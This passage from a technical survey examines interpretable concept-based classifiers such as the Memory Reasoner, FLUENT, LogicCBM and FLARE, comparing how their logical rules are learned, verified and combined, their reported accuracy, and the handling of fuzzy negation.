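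The loss function determines how the formula relates to the label. If the loss penalises the network only for missing members of a class, the formula lists conditions that every member meets. If it penalises the network only for including outsiders, the formula lists conditions that are enough for membership. The experiments mostly use a loss that penalises both errors, which produces an "if and only if" rule.

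### Accuracy, fidelity and length

Barbiero and colleagues tested the entropy-based network on four tasks: predicting whether intensive-care patients survive, telling electoral democracies from other regimes, telling even digits from odd ones, and identifying 200 bird species. Fidelity measures how often the formula's prediction matches the network's. Consistency measures how much the concepts in the formulas overlap across five training runs on different parts of the data.

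| Task | Accuracy of entropy-based network | Accuracy of decision tree | Accuracy of ordinary network | Fidelity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 79.1% | 77.5% | 77.8% | 79.1% | 29% |
| Democracies | 94.5% | 85.6% | 94.5% | 90.9% | 46% |
| Even or odd | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Birds | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.1% | 99.9% | 36% |

The network is about as accurate as an ordinary one. It is clearly more accurate than the decision tree on two tasks, but the researchers limited the tree's height to keep its rules comparably short, which may have reduced the tree's accuracy.

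They measure length by counting the terms of a formula in disjunctive normal form, and they take about nine terms as the most a layperson can handle. Their formulas were far shorter than those from decision trees and Bayesian rule lists (a method that picks the best set from rules mined in advance), and almost as accurate.

The method's weak point is fidelity, which is how often a formula agrees with its network. Ciravegna and colleagues write that the formulas of a network designed to be interpretable will match its predictions perfectly. But for intensive care, where a mistake matters most, formula and network disagree on about one patient in five. The method can produce such disagreements in several ways. "Soft" is missing from the banana formula but still enters the network at 22% of its strength. Rounding gives a fruit with 0.51 for "yellow" the same row as one with 0.99, even if the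 network treats them differently. Combinations absent from the data have no row. The figure for birds may also overstate the agreement. If the comparison runs species by species, a formula that is always false would match the network about 99.5% of the time, because each species is rare.

A hospital could avoid the mismatch by using the formula instead of the network. Everything it had checked would then hold, but it would lose any accuracy advantage the network had. Consistency would still be low, since training again on other patients could produce a formula with mostly different concepts.

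### A memory of rules

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner, from *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, uses its rules in the calculation itself, so no separate formula is needed to approximate the model. It stores a small number of rules for each label, with an upper limit between 3 and 20 in the experiments. In each rule, every concept is positive, negative or irrelevant. In the rule for "banana", for example, "yellow" is positive, "round" is negative and "soft" is irrelevant.

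During training, each rule is stored as a vector, and a small network decodes it into three probabilities per concept, one for each role the concept can have in the rule. Gradient descent can adjust these probabilities. After training, each concept keeps only its most probable role, which makes the rule crisp. A second network, the selector, takes the input and gives each stored rule a probability of being the right one to apply.

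The probability of the label is then

P(label) = sum over all rules of P(rule | input) · m₁ · m₂ · …,

with one factor m for each concept. If p is the probability that the concept is present, m is p for a positive role, 1 − p for a negative role and 1 for an irrelevant one. Suppose the memory contains "yellow and not round" and "soft and not round", and the selector gives them 0.8 and 0.2. For a fruit with 0.7 for "yellow", 0.2 for "round" and 0.9 for "soft", the first rule yields 0.7 · 0.8 = 0.56 and the second 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72. The label's probability is 0.8 · 0.56 + 0.2 · 0.72 = 0.59.

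In the experiments, the researchers rounded the concept scores at 0.5 before applying the rules, to prevent leakage. Each rule is then either true or false, and the label's probability is the total weight the selector gives to the true rules. In the example, both rules are true, so the probability is 1.

Many rules could give correct labels in this way, so training includes a term that favours rules resembling typical members of the class. This term applies only to examples that have the label. A concept contributes 1 if its role agrees with the example, 0 if it disagrees and 0.5 if it is irrelevant. Suppose two yellow bananas, one soft and one hard, share a rule. For "yellow", the positive role scores 1 · 1 = 1 and irrelevance scores 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, so the rule will include "yellow". For "soft", the positive and negative roles both score 0 and irrelevance scores 0.25, so the rule will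 leave out "soft". An undecided role, half positive and half negative, would also score 0.25 for "soft", but it would make the rule only half true for each banana, so the ordinary accuracy term rules it out.

This term makes rules descriptive but long, because they include every property that the examples share, even if the decision doesn't need it. The learned rule for the sooty albatross includes 19 of the 112 bird attributes as they are and negates the other 93. A computer can check a rule of 112 literals, but nobody can take it in at a glance, so for this dataset a user can read everything only in principle.

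### Proving a property of two rules

Verification works by treating the selector's choice as unknown. The paper illustrates this with a memory of two rules, which with suitable names are "apple if round" and "apple if round and not blue". The model's behaviour then follows from two statements:

- The selector chooses exactly one of the two rules.
- The label is "apple" if and only if the chosen rule is true.

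A property is proved if it holds for every combination of concepts and every choice of rule. With two concepts and two rules there are eight cases.

| Round | Blue | If the selector chooses "round" | If it chooses "round and not blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | apple | not apple |
| yes | no | apple | apple |
| no | yes | not apple | not apple |
| no | no | not apple | not apple |

"Every apple is round" and "whatever is round and not blue is an apple" both hold in all eight cases. "Nothing blue is an apple" fails in the first row, where the selector may choose the first rule for a round blue object. An expert can guarantee this property by changing the role of "blue" in the first rule from irrelevant to negative.

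Larger memories can have too many cases for a table and require verification software, but properties of the form "this label implies that literal" are easy to check at any size. Each rule is a conjunction in which a concept has only one role, so every rule is true for some combination of concepts. The property therefore holds exactly when all the label's rules contain the literal.

Any such proof applies to the concepts the model predicts, which may be wrong. If the concept predictor fails to detect that an object is blue, the model may still classify it as an apple. On photographs of celebrities, the Memory Reasoner's concept predictions were 86.8% accurate.

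### Checks on digits and faces

When adding two handwritten digits, the Memory Reasoner found all the correct rules in every run. It received labels for the digits, unlike DCR in its version of this test. The researchers then verified that no sum depends on two different digits appearing in the same image. This is easy to confirm by eye because each rule requires one digit per image and rules out the other nine.

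*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* checked the property "bald implies not wavy hair" on faces, using a memory with twelve concepts from CelebA, and reports that it holds. The printed rules don't strictly prove it. Two of the three rules for wavy hair contain "not bald", but the third requires all twelve concepts at once, including "bald". Such a rule is useful because the model can reject a label only by choosing a rule that is false. The paper dismisses the rule because nobody is both bald and blond. That is reasonable for people, but the concept predictor could still report both. Replacing "bald" with "not bald" in the third rule would complete the proof, and the rule would still be false for practically everyone.

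The same test gives less favorable results for the memory's other two labels. The table omits the rules that require all twelve concepts.

| Label | Remaining rules | Can someone scored as bald get the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Wavy hair | both contain "not bald" | no |
| Male | both contain "not bald" | no |
| Black hair | only one contains "not bald" | yes |

The model also guarantees "bald implies not male", by the same reasoning that establishes "bald implies not wavy hair", so it will never recognise a bald man as male. A likely cause is that few of the celebrities are bald, so "not bald" describes a typical man in the dataset and the errors barely reduce accuracy. The paper doesn't comment on this. The finding is still good evidence for crisp rules, because one can spot the problem in a minute from the printed list, without any photographs. With DCR, one would have to come across enough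 bald men to notice a pattern. The finding also illustrates a limit of verification, which establishes only the properties that somebody thinks of testing.

### Adding and changing rules

An expert can add rules to the memory or change a concept's role in an existing rule. To test adding rules, the researchers allowed at most nine rules per sum in the digit task. This was too few to learn every correct rule, so the model learned merged rules. One rule for the sum 3 left four concepts open (a first digit of 1 or 3 and a second digit of 2 or 0) and negated all the others. It covered both 1 + 2 and 3 + 0.

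After 300 passes through the training data, the researchers added all but one of the missing correct rules for each such case and trained for another 100 passes. The selector learned to use the new rules where they applied. The old rules also improved. Once "1 and 2" was in the memory, the merged rule became "3 and 0". This happened in every run, so a person who knows some of the correct rules can help the model learn the rest.

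The paper suggests changing roles to remove bias. An expert could, for example, make "male" irrelevant in every rule of a classifier. But this alone can't guarantee fairness, because the selector usually receives the whole input and could still choose one rule for men and another for women.

### Rules that also define concepts

In the original Memory Reasoner, an ordinary network predicts the concepts, and rules predict the labels from them. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) also uses rules to predict concepts. A network still predicts some "source" concepts directly from the image. For each of the others, the model stores several rules, and a selector chooses among them using the concepts in those rules and a vector with further information about the image.

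Definitions must not go in circles, with A defined by B and B by A. To prevent this, the model learns a priority number for each concept, and a concept's rules may only mention concepts with a higher number. The rules can form any graph without cycles. This graph represents how the model reasons and need not match causes in the world.

One advantage is that an expert's correction to one concept can spread down the graph, changing both which rule is chosen for each dependent concept and the truth of that rule. In a network that predicts every concept separately, the correction leaves the other concepts unchanged. In the main experiments, the hierarchical model started with similar accuracy to such a network but gained far more from corrections.

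Experts can also shape the graph during training by forbidding one concept from depending on another or by writing rules themselves. In the digit task, Debot and colleagues supplied rules that define 18 concepts in terms of ten others, and the model then stayed accurate with far fewer concept labels. A label for a defined concept can train the network that predicts its source concepts, because the training signal passes back through the rule.

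Verification works as before and now also covers relations between concepts. The researchers give the example of a constraint that whenever the model predicts black wings, it must not predict white wings or a pigeon. They explain how to test such a constraint but report no result. If both wing colours are source concepts, the stored rules can't guarantee that they exclude each other, because neither has a rule.

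The learned rules vary in quality. "Dock if port and tire" is plausible for a collection of vehicle and animal pictures. "Hooves if long neck" fits horses but not swans, which also have long necks. "Black throat if not yellow throat" is wrong for every bird with a white throat. The model can be accurate with such rules only if the selector doesn't pick them for cases where they are wrong.

### Does the list work without the selector?

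This dependence is the main objection to crisp rule lists. If all the rules in a memory were correct, the model could join them with "or" and would need no selector. But the merged rule for the sum 3 is also true of 1 + 0 and 3 + 2, so the correct answer depends on a neural network choosing another rule for those pairs. In an experiment on restaurant reviews, the researchers gave the Memory Reasoner the rules of a decision tree and prevented it from learning any others. It still outperformed the tree, which they attribute to the selector.

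The 2024 paper proves that the selector can even determine the decision by itself. Something close to this happened on CelebA when the model had a single concept, "five o'clock shadow". For each label, it learned one rule that is always true, one that requires the shadow and one that excludes it. Together, these rules let the selector give any answer for any face, and the paper acknowledges that they aren't meaningful.

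The first of the researchers' three replies is that a verified property holds whichever rule the selector chooses. This is correct and is the strongest argument for the design, but it covers only properties that all the rules share. When one rule would accept an input and another would reject it, the list doesn't determine the outcome. The second reply is that the training term for typical examples should ensure that the selector chooses a rule because it describes the input. That term applies only to inputs that have the label. When the model rejects a label, the chosen rule may have nothing to do with the input, as with the rule that requires all twelve facial attributes.

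In the hierarchical paper, Debot and colleagues add that faulty rules are "not a problem", since only the selected rule has to give the correct prediction. This is true for accuracy, but it means that a person who reads the list in advance may be reading a rule that is false in general and acceptable only because of a selection that nobody can inspect.

Giving the selector only the concept predictions, as in the main digit experiment, removes any hidden route from the image to the label. This works when the concepts are sufficient for the task, as digits are for sums. When they are insufficient, the restriction would remove the extra information that the model uses to stay accurate.

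### Rules written by experts

FLUENT, the system in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026), uses rules written by experts and chooses among them with a probability formula instead of a neural selector. In the paper's main example, a bee is a green metallic sweat bee if it has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, and has neither a fuzzy body nor dense hair on its hind legs. Rules may also join conditions with "or". The experts must ensure that exactly one rule is true of each image.

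One network predicts the label and others predict the concepts. All of them make mistakes, so FLUENT uses their error rates on labelled test images. A rule's score is

The formula multiplies P(predicted label | rule's label) by the sum, over all concept combinations that satisfy the rule, of the product of P(predicted state | true state) · P(true state).

For example, suppose the networks report the label "sweat bee" and the concepts "green" and "fuzzy". Rule A assigns "sweat bee" to bees that are green and not fuzzy, and rule B assigns another label to bees that are fuzzy and not green, so each rule conflicts with one of the reported concepts. Suppose also that 30% of bees are green and 40% are fuzzy. The networks detect each property 90% of the time when it is present, but they also report "green" for 10% of bees that aren't green and "fuzzy" for 20% of bees that aren't fuzzy. They report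 "sweat bee" with a probability of 0.95 for true sweat bees and 0.03 for other bees. Rule A then scores 0.95 · 0.9 · 0.3 · 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.031, and rule B scores 0.03 · 0.1 · 0.7 · 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.0008. FLUENT divides each score by their sum and chooses rule A with 98% confidence, in effect treating the "fuzzy" prediction as an error.

FLUENT shows the user the chosen rule with pictures. For a concept that the rule requires, it highlights the part of the image that matters most to the concept predictor. It can't highlight a concept that the rule excludes, because the image doesn't contain it, so it finds a similar picture that does. Someone who doesn't know what dense hair on a bee's hind legs looks like can then see what is missing.

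The researchers tested FLUENT with twelve pretrained image networks. On artificial images with 16 concepts and six rules, the best network led to the correct rule in 96.7% of cases. Finding the correct rule depended on accurate concept predictions. Two versions of one network both predicted more than 94% of labels correctly, but the version with 93.3% concept accuracy led to the correct rule in 93.7% of cases, while the version with 56.9% concept accuracy did so in only 54.0%. The rules helped when the label predictor was poor. With one network, the label belonging to the chosen rule was right in 85.3% of cases, compared with 39.0% for the network's own label.

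On photographs of bees, the chosen rule's label was less accurate than the network's own for all twelve networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. These figures are only a rough guide, because nobody checked which concepts were visible in each photograph and the data for estimating error rates included all the test images. The confidence values also need caution, since one network's averaged 0.967 although only 85.8% of its rules were correct. The score can also favour short rules, because each rule's score depends only on the concepts it mentions.

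FLUENT guarantees that every rule is one an expert would endorse, which neither LENs nor the Memory Reasoner can do. But it chooses the rule after the classifier has predicted the label, and according to the paper, the rule doesn't reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. The classifier's label stands even when the chosen rule belongs to a different label. A proof about the experts' rules therefore wouldn't establish which labels the classifier will give.

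## Rules as weighted evidence, and how the methods compare in accuracy

The Memory Reasoner and FLUENT both choose one rule for each input, and that choice is their weak point. A model that treats rules as evidence instead applies every rule to every input. Each rule adds points to a label's score, or subtracts them, in proportion to its truth degree, and the model predicts the label with the highest score.

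### The case for adding up

One mispredicted concept can make a whole conjunction nearly false. Suppose a rule for "banana" joins ten literals that are all completely true of a fruit, but the concept predictor gives one of them a value of 0.1. The whole rule then drops to 0.1, whether "and" is computed as the minimum or the product. If the same ten literals were separate rules worth one point each, the mistake would lower the score only from 10 to 9.1. The Memory Reasoner's results on celebrity photographs showed that such mistakes are common.

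A sum also has no hidden step after the concepts. The rules and their points stay the same for every input, so anyone with the list and the concept scores can calculate the prediction by hand. With DCR and the Memory Reasoner, a network must first generate or select the rule for each input.

Short rules can represent decisions that a linear layer cannot, provided that some of them join two concepts. For exclusive or, three rules are enough. "A" and "B" each add 1 point, "A and B" subtracts 2, and the score starts at −0.5. The score is then 0.5 if exactly one concept holds and −0.5 otherwise. With truth degrees of 0.8 and 0.3 and the product as "and", the three rules contribute 0.8 + 0.3 − 2 · 0.24 = 0.62, which matches the direct formula for soft exclusive or.

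### LogicCBM: pairs of concepts and sixteen gates

Vemuri and colleagues put a layer of logic between the concepts and the usual linear layer, and call the result LogicCBM. Each unit of the new layer combines two concepts with a gate, a logical operation on two inputs. There are sixteen gates, because two yes-or-no concepts have four combinations of values and a gate can be true or false for each. LogicCBM uses the product version of every gate. The table gives five of them, with their results for truth degrees of 0.8 and 0.3.

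| Gate | Formula | Result for a = 0.8, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | ab | 0.24 |
| A and not B | a − ab | 0.56 |
| A or B | a + b − ab | 0.86 |
| exactly one of A and B | a + b − 2ab | 0.62 |
| if A then B | 1 − a + ab | 0.44 |

The other eleven are variants of these, the single concepts and their negations, and the constants "true" and "false".

Gradient descent can't train a discrete choice of gate, so each unit learns a share for every gate, and the shares add up to 1. The unit computes all sixteen gates, multiplies each result by its share and outputs the largest product. Suppose a unit for "furry" and "whiskers" has a share of 0.6 for "and" and 0.4 for "exactly one". An animal with 0.9 for "furry" and 0.8 for "whiskers" gets 0.6 · 0.72 = 0.43 from "and" and 0.4 · 0.26 = 0.10 from "exactly one", so the output is 0.43. An animal with 0.9 for "furry" and 0.1 for "whiskers" gets 0.05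 from "and" and 0.33 from "exactly one", so the output is 0.33.

Unless training pushes one gate's share close to 1, a unit can act as different gates on different inputs. To find out which gates a class uses, Vemuri and colleagues run that class's images through the model and average over the gates that gave the largest values. A printed rule such as "furry and whiskers" may therefore describe only some of the images.

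The linear layer then gives each unit's output a weight for every class. The next table compares this second stage with two others by the percentage of validation images classified correctly. The animal dataset has 50 species and 85 attributes. CIFAR-100 has 100 kinds of everyday things, for which a language model proposed 925 concepts.

| Second stage | Birds | Animals | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
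| Linear layer | 75.2 | 88.8 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary neural network | 72.6 | 89.2 | 65.0 |
| LogicCBM | 81.1 | 90.0 | 68.5 |

Vemuri and colleagues first let training decide which two concepts each unit receives. They report that random pairs did equally well on all the datasets, so they used random pairs afterward. For the birds, the model uses 250 pairs chosen at random from the 48,516 that 312 attributes allow. Pairing concepts that tend to be active together made practically no difference for the animals, and lowered accuracy by about one point for the birds and nearly four for CIFAR-100. The researchers suggest that the later layers learn to use whatever pairs they get, and that the logic layer has enough redundancy to contain some useful ones.

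This helps training but makes it harder to learn anything from the rules. One of the paper's example rules is that a grasshopper sparrow has either a grey primary colour or an olive belly, but not both. These two attributes were paired at random. The learned weight shows that the combination helps to recognise the species in this data, but the model never compared it with the tens of thousands of other pairs.

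When the researchers kept only eight simple gates, including "and" and "or" but not "exclusive or", accuracy on birds fell to 63.3%, well below that of the plain linear layer. They conclude that the variety of gates matters. In principle, the linear layer could rebuild "exclusive or" by subtracting "and" from "or", but it would need two units with the same pair of inputs, which random pairing seldom provides. Stacking logic layers to build longer rules also lowered accuracy on birds, from 81.6% with one layer to 77.6% with two and 58.8% with three, although the deeper versions also had fewer units per layer.

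### FLARE: short fuzzy rules with signed points

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez published FLARE (Fuzzy Learned-Antecedent Rule Evidence), a method mainly for tables of data, in November 2026. It describes each measured quantity with overlapping labels, such as "young" and "young adult" for age. Each label is fully true over one range and fades out as the next fades in, so the degrees for any value always add up to 1. The 27-year-old who is young to degree 0.92 is a young adult to degree 0.08. Training can move the boundaries between labels.

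A rule joins up to three conditions with the product, and most rules have only one. The score of a class is

score = b + w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + …,

where each T is the truth degree of a rule, each w is the number of points that the rule gives to the class, and b is a starting value. Points can be negative, so a rule can count against a class.

The paper's example predicts whether a person earns at most $50,000 a year. A single score is enough because there are only two classes. A positive total means "at most $50,000" and a negative one means "more". The person is a 27-year-old woman with a master's degree who has never married and works 40 hours a week. Her score starts at −1.13.

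| Rule | Points | Truth degree | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| not living in a family | +1.79 | 1.00 | +1.79 |
| young | +1.13 | 0.92 | +1.04 |
| young or younger, never married, and working hours fairly high or lower | +0.87 | 0.92 | +0.80 |
| postgraduate education | −0.73 | 1.00 | −0.73 |
| female | +0.33 | 1.00 | +0.33 |
| working hours low or lower | +1.16 | 0.19 | +0.22 |
| young adult | +0.47 | 0.08 | +0.04 |

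The third rule's three conditions are true of her to degrees 0.92, 1 and 1, which multiply to 0.92. The starting value and the seven contributions add up to 2.36. The model's other 28 rules, each true of her to degree 0.10 at most, add about 0.5, bringing the total to 2.85. FLARE therefore predicts an income of at most $50,000. Her academic degree counts against this prediction, but her age and household outweigh it.

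When FLARE's inputs are concepts, each concept has two labels: "true", with the concept's own degree c, and "false", with 1 − c. If the rule "yellow" gives w points to "banana" and the rule "not yellow" gives v, together they contribute wc + v(1 − c) = v + (w − v)c, which is a constant plus a weight times the concept score. All the one-condition rules together therefore amount to an ordinary linear layer, and only the rules that join two concepts add anything new. Every formula in LogicCBM's gate table likewise combines only a constant, a, b and the product ab, so once each unit has a single gate, LogicCBM is also a linear model with some products of concepts added.

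### How much the rules themselves matter

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez designed FLARE after analyzing four published methods that learn rules or decision trees by gradient descent. They tested these methods on 42 tabular datasets, then kept the rules each method had found and fitted new weights to them with logistic regression. As a control, they did the same with random rules of the same size. Scores are macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, with a maximum of 100. A class's F1 score combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class's examples that the model finds.

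| Method | As published | Own rules, new weights | Random rules, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 67.0 | 71.3 | 66.3 |
| RL-Net | 63.5 | 66.6 | 52.5 |
| GradTree | 60.8 | 61.5 | 51.8 |
| DR-Net | 57.9 | 59.5 | 51.2 |

New weights raised all four averages, though the gain for DR-Net was not statistically significant. As a further control, the researchers generated 30 decision trees with entirely random splits, used their leaves (up to 960) as rules, and learned only the weights. This model scored 72.2, higher than any published differentiable rule learner they tested and all four reweighted versions in the table.

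Finding good rules still helps. At equal size, the learned rules beat the random ones by 5 to 14 points, so the random trees do well partly because there are so many of them. The standard of comparison was also low. On the same 42 tables, logistic regression without rules scored 73.7 and an ordinary decision tree 73.5. FLARE reached 77.7 after tuning, about level with random forests and one point below the best methods, which combine many trees. The best other rule learner in the comparison was RRL, at 70.0.

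In FLARE, learning the conditions added between 0.9 and 2.5 points over keeping the initial random ones, but it added nothing on concept tasks. Learned conditions scored 39.1 on bird photographs and 10.8 on photographs of scenes, while random ones scored 39.5 and 11.9. This matches what Vemuri and colleagues found with random pairs. With only about a hundred concepts and 960 rules, random rules already cover most of the single literals. Learning the conditions helped much more when the inputs were thousands of words. It raised accuracy on one network of documents from about 50% to over 70%, because a random conjunction of rare words is hardly ever true.

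Another experiment matters more for people who want to use the rules as explanations. The researchers created four tasks with ten concepts, in which a known conjunction defines each class. Every version of FLARE got a perfect score. But a version with 960 rules contained 90% of the true conjunctions when it learned its conditions, and only 42% when it kept random ones. For a smaller version, the figures were 46% and 8%. So a model can classify perfectly even when most of the correct rules are missing from its list.

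The same experiments support summing the rules' contributions. When each rule could contribute to only one class, as in most older rule systems, the score on datasets with more than two classes fell by 5 to 28 points. Counting only the ten largest contributions to each decision lowered the score by one point on average, and counting only the five rules with the highest truth degrees lowered it by about three.

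### The same concepts, different second stages

The fairest comparison of second stages gives all of them the same concept scores. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did this for 200 bird species with 112 concepts, 717 kinds of scenes with 102 concepts, and five groups of skin diagnoses with 12 concepts. They trained the concept predictor first, then froze it. They trained each second stage on either annotated or predicted concepts, but always tested it on predicted ones. The results are again macro-F1 scores.

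| Second stage | Birds, annotated | Birds, predicted | Scenes, annotated | Scenes, predicted | Skin, annotated | Skin, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 44.3 | 43.9 | 12.7 | 12.4 | 35.1 | 45.4 |
| Logistic regression | 45.5 | 43.6 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 39.5 | 36.5 |
| LogicCBM | 40.4 | 38.5 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 33.0 | 28.8 |
| RRL | 29.9 | 28.5 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 36.7 | 28.1 |
| DCR | 23.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 31.8 |

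FLARE is the best rule-based method in five of the six columns, but its lead over logistic regression is much less clear. Logistic regression is ahead in two columns and practically level in two more. FLARE's one large advantage, nearly nine points on skin diagnoses, was measured on a test set of 395 images. Since FLARE's one-condition rules over concepts amount to a linear layer, we should expect a near tie unless combinations of concepts matter a great deal for the task.

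Whether rules that join concepts matter depends on the dataset. Turan and colleagues compared a linear layer with an ordinary neural network on identical concepts. The network raised accuracy from 68.6% to only 69.0% on ImageNet, from 75.4% to 79.3% on CIFAR-100, and from 58.8% to 70.1% on COCOLogic, where logical combinations of objects in real photographs define the classes. Rules that join concepts can help most on tasks like COCOLogic, and the bird, scene and skin-image tasks in the table are probably not of this kind.

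LogicCBM is worse than logistic regression in every column of the table, yet in its own paper it beat the linear layer by six points on birds. The main reason is probably that Vemuri and colleagues train the concept predictor and the second stage together, so the concept predictor can adapt to the second stage, which a frozen one can't. For the birds, they give concept errors only a hundredth of the weight of label errors. When they raised this to a tenth, LogicCBM's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 47.2%, and with equal weights it fell to 41.9%. When they trained the logic directly on the annotated attributes, without images, it reached 64%. LogicCBM is thus 17 points more accurate with the jointly trained concept scores than with the annotations, which suggests that those scores contain information about the species that the annotations lack.

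The linear layer in that paper was trained with the same settings, so the comparison was fair. It shows that logic gates help when the concepts can adjust to them. The gap between the papers is even larger for scenes. Vemuri and colleagues report about 85% accuracy for both LogicCBM and the linear layer, while LogicCBM's macro-F1 in the frozen-predictor test is 7 to 8 points. The difference in measures can't explain this gap, because the dataset has about 20 images per class, and macro-F1 usually stays close to accuracy when classes are equal in size.

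Bird results from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers used different annotations. Koh and colleagues' models, with error rates of about 20% to 24%, had an easier task because the majority vote gave all birds of a species the same 112 values, which nearly identify the species. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used the separate annotations of each photograph, which differ within a species when a wing is hidden or two annotators disagree. With these annotations, even the best second stage stays below 46.

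### Why DCR's results differ so much between papers

In the original comparison, DCR showed gains of up to 25% over interpretable models, but later comparisons are far less favourable. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, DCR was the weakest model on the celebrities dataset and among the weakest on two others. Four of that paper's six authors had also worked on DCR.

| Model | Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | Celebrities (CelebA) | Birds |
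|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 45.2 | 49.0 | 50.6 |
| Decision tree | 83.2 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| Concept embeddings | 83.3 | 65.4 | 57.0 |
| DCR | 67.3 | 35.7 | 50.0 |
| Memory Reasoner | 85.1 | 63.2 | 60.1 |
| Network without concepts | 88.7 | 65.3 | 64.1 |

These figures don't contradict the original ones directly, because almost everything about the tests is different.

| | DCR's designers | Memory Reasoner paper | FLARE paper |
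|---|---|---|---|
| Concept scores | truth degrees | rounded to true or false | truth degrees |
| Source of the embeddings | the input | the input | the concept scores only |
| Training | mostly concepts first | concepts and labels together | concepts first |
| Measure | ROC AUC | all labels right; ROC AUC for birds | macro-F1 |

The choice of measure alone can change how the methods compare. For reviews and celebrities, the Memory Reasoner paper counts an example as correct only if every label is right. Celebrities have three labels, so a model that gets each one right 71% of the time, with independent errors, scores 36%, which is about DCR's result. ROC AUC is less strict, because a model that ranks the examples correctly gets a perfect score even if all its outputs are below 0.5, so that it never assigns the label.

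DCR's soft rules were designed for degrees of truth, which rounding removed. But every model in that comparison had to use rounded concepts, and rounding did little harm to a decision tree on the reviews. The tree scored 83.2%, 16 points higher than DCR.

DCR scored 50.0 on birds in all three runs, which is exactly chance. This seems to reflect a failure of training more than the limits of DCR. The test covered only the first ten of the 200 species, and each makes up about 0.5% of the photographs, so a model can do well in training by always answering "no". To counter this, the researchers reduced the weight of negative examples to 0.005 for their own model and gave positive examples a weight of 200 in XGBoost. They describe no such correction for DCR. Even the network without concepts reached only 64.1, so the test could hardly separate good models from bad ones.

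The number of concepts is probably part of the problem too. The researchers ran DCR with the product and a temperature of 10. Under DCR's relevance formula, this makes practically all 112 bird attributes relevant while their raw scores are similar, which is likely early in training. If every literal is still undecided at 0.5, the product of 112 of them is about 2 × 10⁻³⁴, too small to guide gradient descent. DCR works well with few concepts. When Vemuri and colleagues tested it on artificial images of three-dimensional shapes whose classes follow known logical formulas, it misclassified 0.4% to 1.7% of them. LogicCBM made no errors, but it has a ready-made gate for exclusive or, which DCR has to build from "and", "or" and "not".

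The FLARE comparison removes the source of DCR's advantage. Its second stages receive only concept scores, so Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez computed DCR's embeddings from those scores. These embeddings can't contain any information about the image that the scores don't. The comparison is unfair to DCR as a complete system, but it shows how good DCR's rules are when every model has the same information, which the original experiments did not. On birds, DCR is 18 to 22 points behind logistic regression. On scenes it scores almost zero, as would a model that gave every photograph the same label, so training seems to have failed there too. The researchers tried temperatures of 10 and 1 as well as the original 100, so a single bad temperature setting doesn't explain the low scores.

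Large vocabularies also make DCR slow. A linear layer needs one multiplication for each concept-class pair, but DCR has to compute a role and a relevance for each pair. With the vocabulary that Turan and colleagues used, DCR would have had to process ten million pairs for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million images, so one pass through the data would have taken days.

### Can anyone read a sum of rules?

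The main objection to weighted evidence is that the list of rules gets long. FLARE normally trains eight models of 120 rules each and averages them. Because the scores are sums, the average is also a single list, but it contains about 270 different rules on the 42 tables. The list can be even longer for birds, where the 112 concepts allow 224 one-condition rules and the eight models can add up to 160 conjunctions. Each rule has a separate number of points for each of 200 species, so there can be up to 76,800 numbers in total. Logistic regression uses about 22,400 and is just as accurate.

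Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, cite research in which users preferred explanations with only a few concepts, but add that a short explanation isn't necessarily a good one. In the models they examined, high accuracy often came with lower precision, meaning that many of the concepts a model used for an image were not present in it.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez respond with a smaller version of FLARE, a single model that starts with 40 rules and keeps 33 on average, with 1.4 conditions each. It scores 74.0 on the 42 tables, compared with 77.2 for the full version with default settings. The smaller version is still four points better than RRL, but only 0.3 points better than logistic regression. It is about level with RuleFit, an older method that adds up weighted rules and scores 74.4 with 378 of them.

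The income example comes from this small version, so one can judge how readable it is. The complete list has 35 rules, 27 of them with a single condition, and fits on half a page. A reader can quickly see that being female and being Black count as evidence of a low income, which an employer or a bank would want to know before using the model. The effect of age is harder to see because it is spread over seven rules. One rule subtracts 0.72 points for people with little education, fairly high capital gains and Scotland as their native country. It looks like a leftover from training, but nothing in the list marks it as less trustworthy than the others.

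The reply is incomplete for concepts because the researchers tested the small version only on tabular data, so nobody knows how much accuracy it would lose with 33 rules on 200 bird species. They also did not measure whether people understand the rules or whether a second training run would produce similar ones.

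## Does one minus the truth degree mean "not"?

DCR, LogicCBM and FLARE all negate a concept by subtracting its truth degree from 1. This gives the ordinary "not" at 0 and 1, but it may not in between, for example when a restaurant is noisy to degree 0.5. Such cases are common because most concept names are vague, and a word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry.

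### What a fuzzy "not" must do

A fuzzy negation is a function n that turns the truth degree of a statement into the truth degree of its denial. It must swap the extremes, so n(0) = 1 and n(1) = 0. It must also reverse order, so that if one restaurant is noisier than another, "not noisy" is never truer of the noisier one. Standard negation, n(x) = 1 − x, also cancels when applied twice, so "not not noisy" has the same degree as "noisy".

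Two families of functions share this property: Sugeno's, n(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + λx) with λ above −1, and Yager's, n(x) = (1 − xʷ)^(1/w) with w above 0. Both include standard negation, at λ = 0 and w = 1. In Gödel's negation, by contrast, "not x" has degree 1 when x is 0 and degree 0 otherwise, so negating twice turns any degree above 0 into 1.

| Negation | n(0.3) | n(0.5) | n(0.9) | "Not not x" at x = 0.3 | Where x and "not x" are equally true |
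|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Sugeno, λ = 3 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
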